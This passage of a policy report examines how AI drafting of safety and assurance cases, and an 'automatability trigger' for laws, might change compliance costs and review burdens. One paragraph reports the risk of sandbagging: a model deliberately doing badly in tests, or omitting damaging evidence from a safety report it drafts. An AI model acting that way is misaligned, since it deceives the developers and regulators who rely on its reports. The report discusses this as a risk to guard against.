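*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system and an example of its use at a small company that makes a wildfire detector. The system searched the company's files and wrote 70 assurance cases (the general term for arguments of this kind) about the detector's compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Of the cases' 356 items of evidence, 307 cited a document. The other 49 didn't, but they were still useful because they showed where the company might lack documentation.

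Because a citation does not show that a statement is true, Ikhwantri and colleagues built a checker to judge whether each piece of evidence supported its claim. It was right 88% of the time on records from an outside auditor, but that test had only 24 items. In a separate exercise, the company's product owner, who is also one of the paper's authors, agreed with at most half of the checker's judgements. Ikhwantri and colleagues do not report any hours saved. They also found that meeting a higher security level would require changes to the company's practice rather than further work on the argument.

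AI might help more with the shortage of expertise. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) suggests that step-by-step guidance from an AI model would let developers without safety training do some hazard analysis, so that specialists could cover more projects. This would reduce part of the gap-closing cost. The paper also warns against relying too much on the model, and developers without safety training are the least able to notice when its guidance is wrong.

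### Longer documents and a biased author

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that assurance cases often run to hundreds of pages, and that some offshore safety cases had passed 1,000 pages by 2019, before AI models could draft them. When another hundred pages take almost no effort to write, a developer has little reason to leave them out, but reading them still takes time. At five minutes each, the 356 items of evidence for the wildfire detector would take a reviewer about 30 hours. AI drafting could therefore reduce the time spent writing safety cases but increase the time spent reviewing them.

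Yu and colleagues propose using AI models as reviewers too, but Ikhwantri and colleagues say that AI reviewers often give vague assessments because they do not have access to the technical background. If one model writes the case and another reviews it, it may also happen that nobody at the company or the regulator understands the argument. A regulator could require a short main argument that a named manager has to defend in an interview. It could also charge by the hour for review, as Victoria did, so that a developer pays more for submitting a longer document.

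A developer's best tool for drafting a safety case may be the model whose safety is in question. Goemans and colleagues discuss "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. They thought this very unlikely in the models of 2024, but a model capable of it could also leave damaging evidence out of a report. Even an honest model will supply reasons why it is safe if its developer asks for them. This is the confirmation bias that Leveson described, and automation makes the resulting one-sided arguments much cheaper to produce.

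Human checking is only a partial remedy. *The Competence Shadow* theorizes that AI-generated analysis weakens its users' reasoning in four ways, and that the effects multiply. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that generated arguments can look sound even when they lack coherence or are missing links to evidence.

It seems safer to have a different model write the draft, and to have staff list the hazards before they see the model's list. Developers could also use AI to look for flaws in the argument. Ikhwantri and colleagues mention existing tools that suggest possible flaws for engineers to investigate, and Barrett and colleagues recommend outside "safety-case red-teamers" to find such flaws.

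### How much each developer would save

The invented Developers A and B from the start of the report show how the savings would differ. Each row of the table adds a further saving to the one above:

| $ million in one year | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost today | 4 | 23 |
| Documentation and review cost half as much | 3 | 22 |
| Gap closing also costs a third less | 3 | 17 |
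| Delay also costs half as much | 2 | 14 |

Cheaper documentation and review cut Developer A's costs by 25% but Developer B's by only 4%. Halving the documentation cost in the two-firm example likewise barely helped the less mature firm. Developer B would need cheaper testing and safeguards to save substantially more.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, lists tasks that future AI systems could do cheaply. They include filing reports, writing to regulators, running safety tests, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and much of cybersecurity. Faster tests would also shorten some delays. But according to the paper, AI could not guard a data centre, replace the human participants that some tests need, or shorten a waiting period fixed by law. A cheap test also wouldn't help much if it showed that the model was dangerous and the developer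 had no safeguard to add.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

The Institute's paper, written by two people who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, argues that the cost of reaching any given level of safety assurance should fall as AI improves, so cost forecasts that ignore this will be too high. A rule that is not worth its cost today may become worthwhile later. In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, if the rule's yearly cost fell from $100 million to $20 million, it would break even by reducing the disaster's annual probability by 0.02 percentage points rather than 0.1.

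Falling compliance costs are a good reason to pass a law now that takes effect later, but only if the rule's costs would exceed its benefits today. Suppose a rule would cost $100 million a year and prevent $200 million of expected harm a year from the start. Each year of delay would then lose a net $100 million, no matter how much cheaper the rule later became.

The paper's mechanism for timing a law is an "automatability trigger", which brings the law into force only when AI can do the compliance work cheaply. Its sample bill would penalise the unauthorised export of a model's weights if the model cost more than $10 million in computing to train and made it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could identify such models. The tool would have to:

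- wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- be available to every covered company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation
- produce a summary that a person could easily check.

The numbers are only illustrations. A trigger is attractive because it limits the cost for every company, while revenue and computing thresholds only direct the cost to companies that can probably afford it. It also gives software companies advance notice of a market for such tools.

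The Secretary, a political appointee, would decide whether a tool was good enough. A Secretary who opposed the law could keep rejecting tools, and one who favoured it could approve a weak one. The bill's phrase "reasonable discretion" might give a court some grounds to intervene, but it is hard to establish from evidence whether a tool is good enough. Even if a tool made no mistakes, the Secretary would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous to be 95% confident that it missed no more than 1% of dangerous models. There are unlikely to be 300 such models, and establishing that each one was dangerous would require slow experiments with people.

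Companies could game the condition too. Leading AI developers are among those best placed to build the tool, and they could delay their own regulation by not selling it or by pricing it at $11,000. A software company hoping for customers has the opposite incentive and might test its tool on easy examples. Once the law was in force, a developer could give the tool incomplete information. The paper addresses this last problem by proposing to deny legal protection to companies that mislead the tool. It also warns that a few suppliers could charge too much.

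A trigger would be harder to write for safety cases because no single evaluation's price could represent the whole cost. If the Secretary measured everything developers would have to spend, the figure would include the cost of closing gaps, and a developer could help delay the law by leaving its gaps open. If the Secretary counted only drafting and testing, the law could take effect while Developer B still faced most of its costs.

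The paper acknowledges that a trigger could bring a law into force too late, if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. This risk is serious in the case of pathogens, since a tool that can recognise dangerous biological help may need much of the same knowledge as a model that can give it. A legislature could limit the risk by setting a latest start date for the law, whatever the tools cost, or by starting it early if a model crosses a specified danger threshold in any developer's tests.
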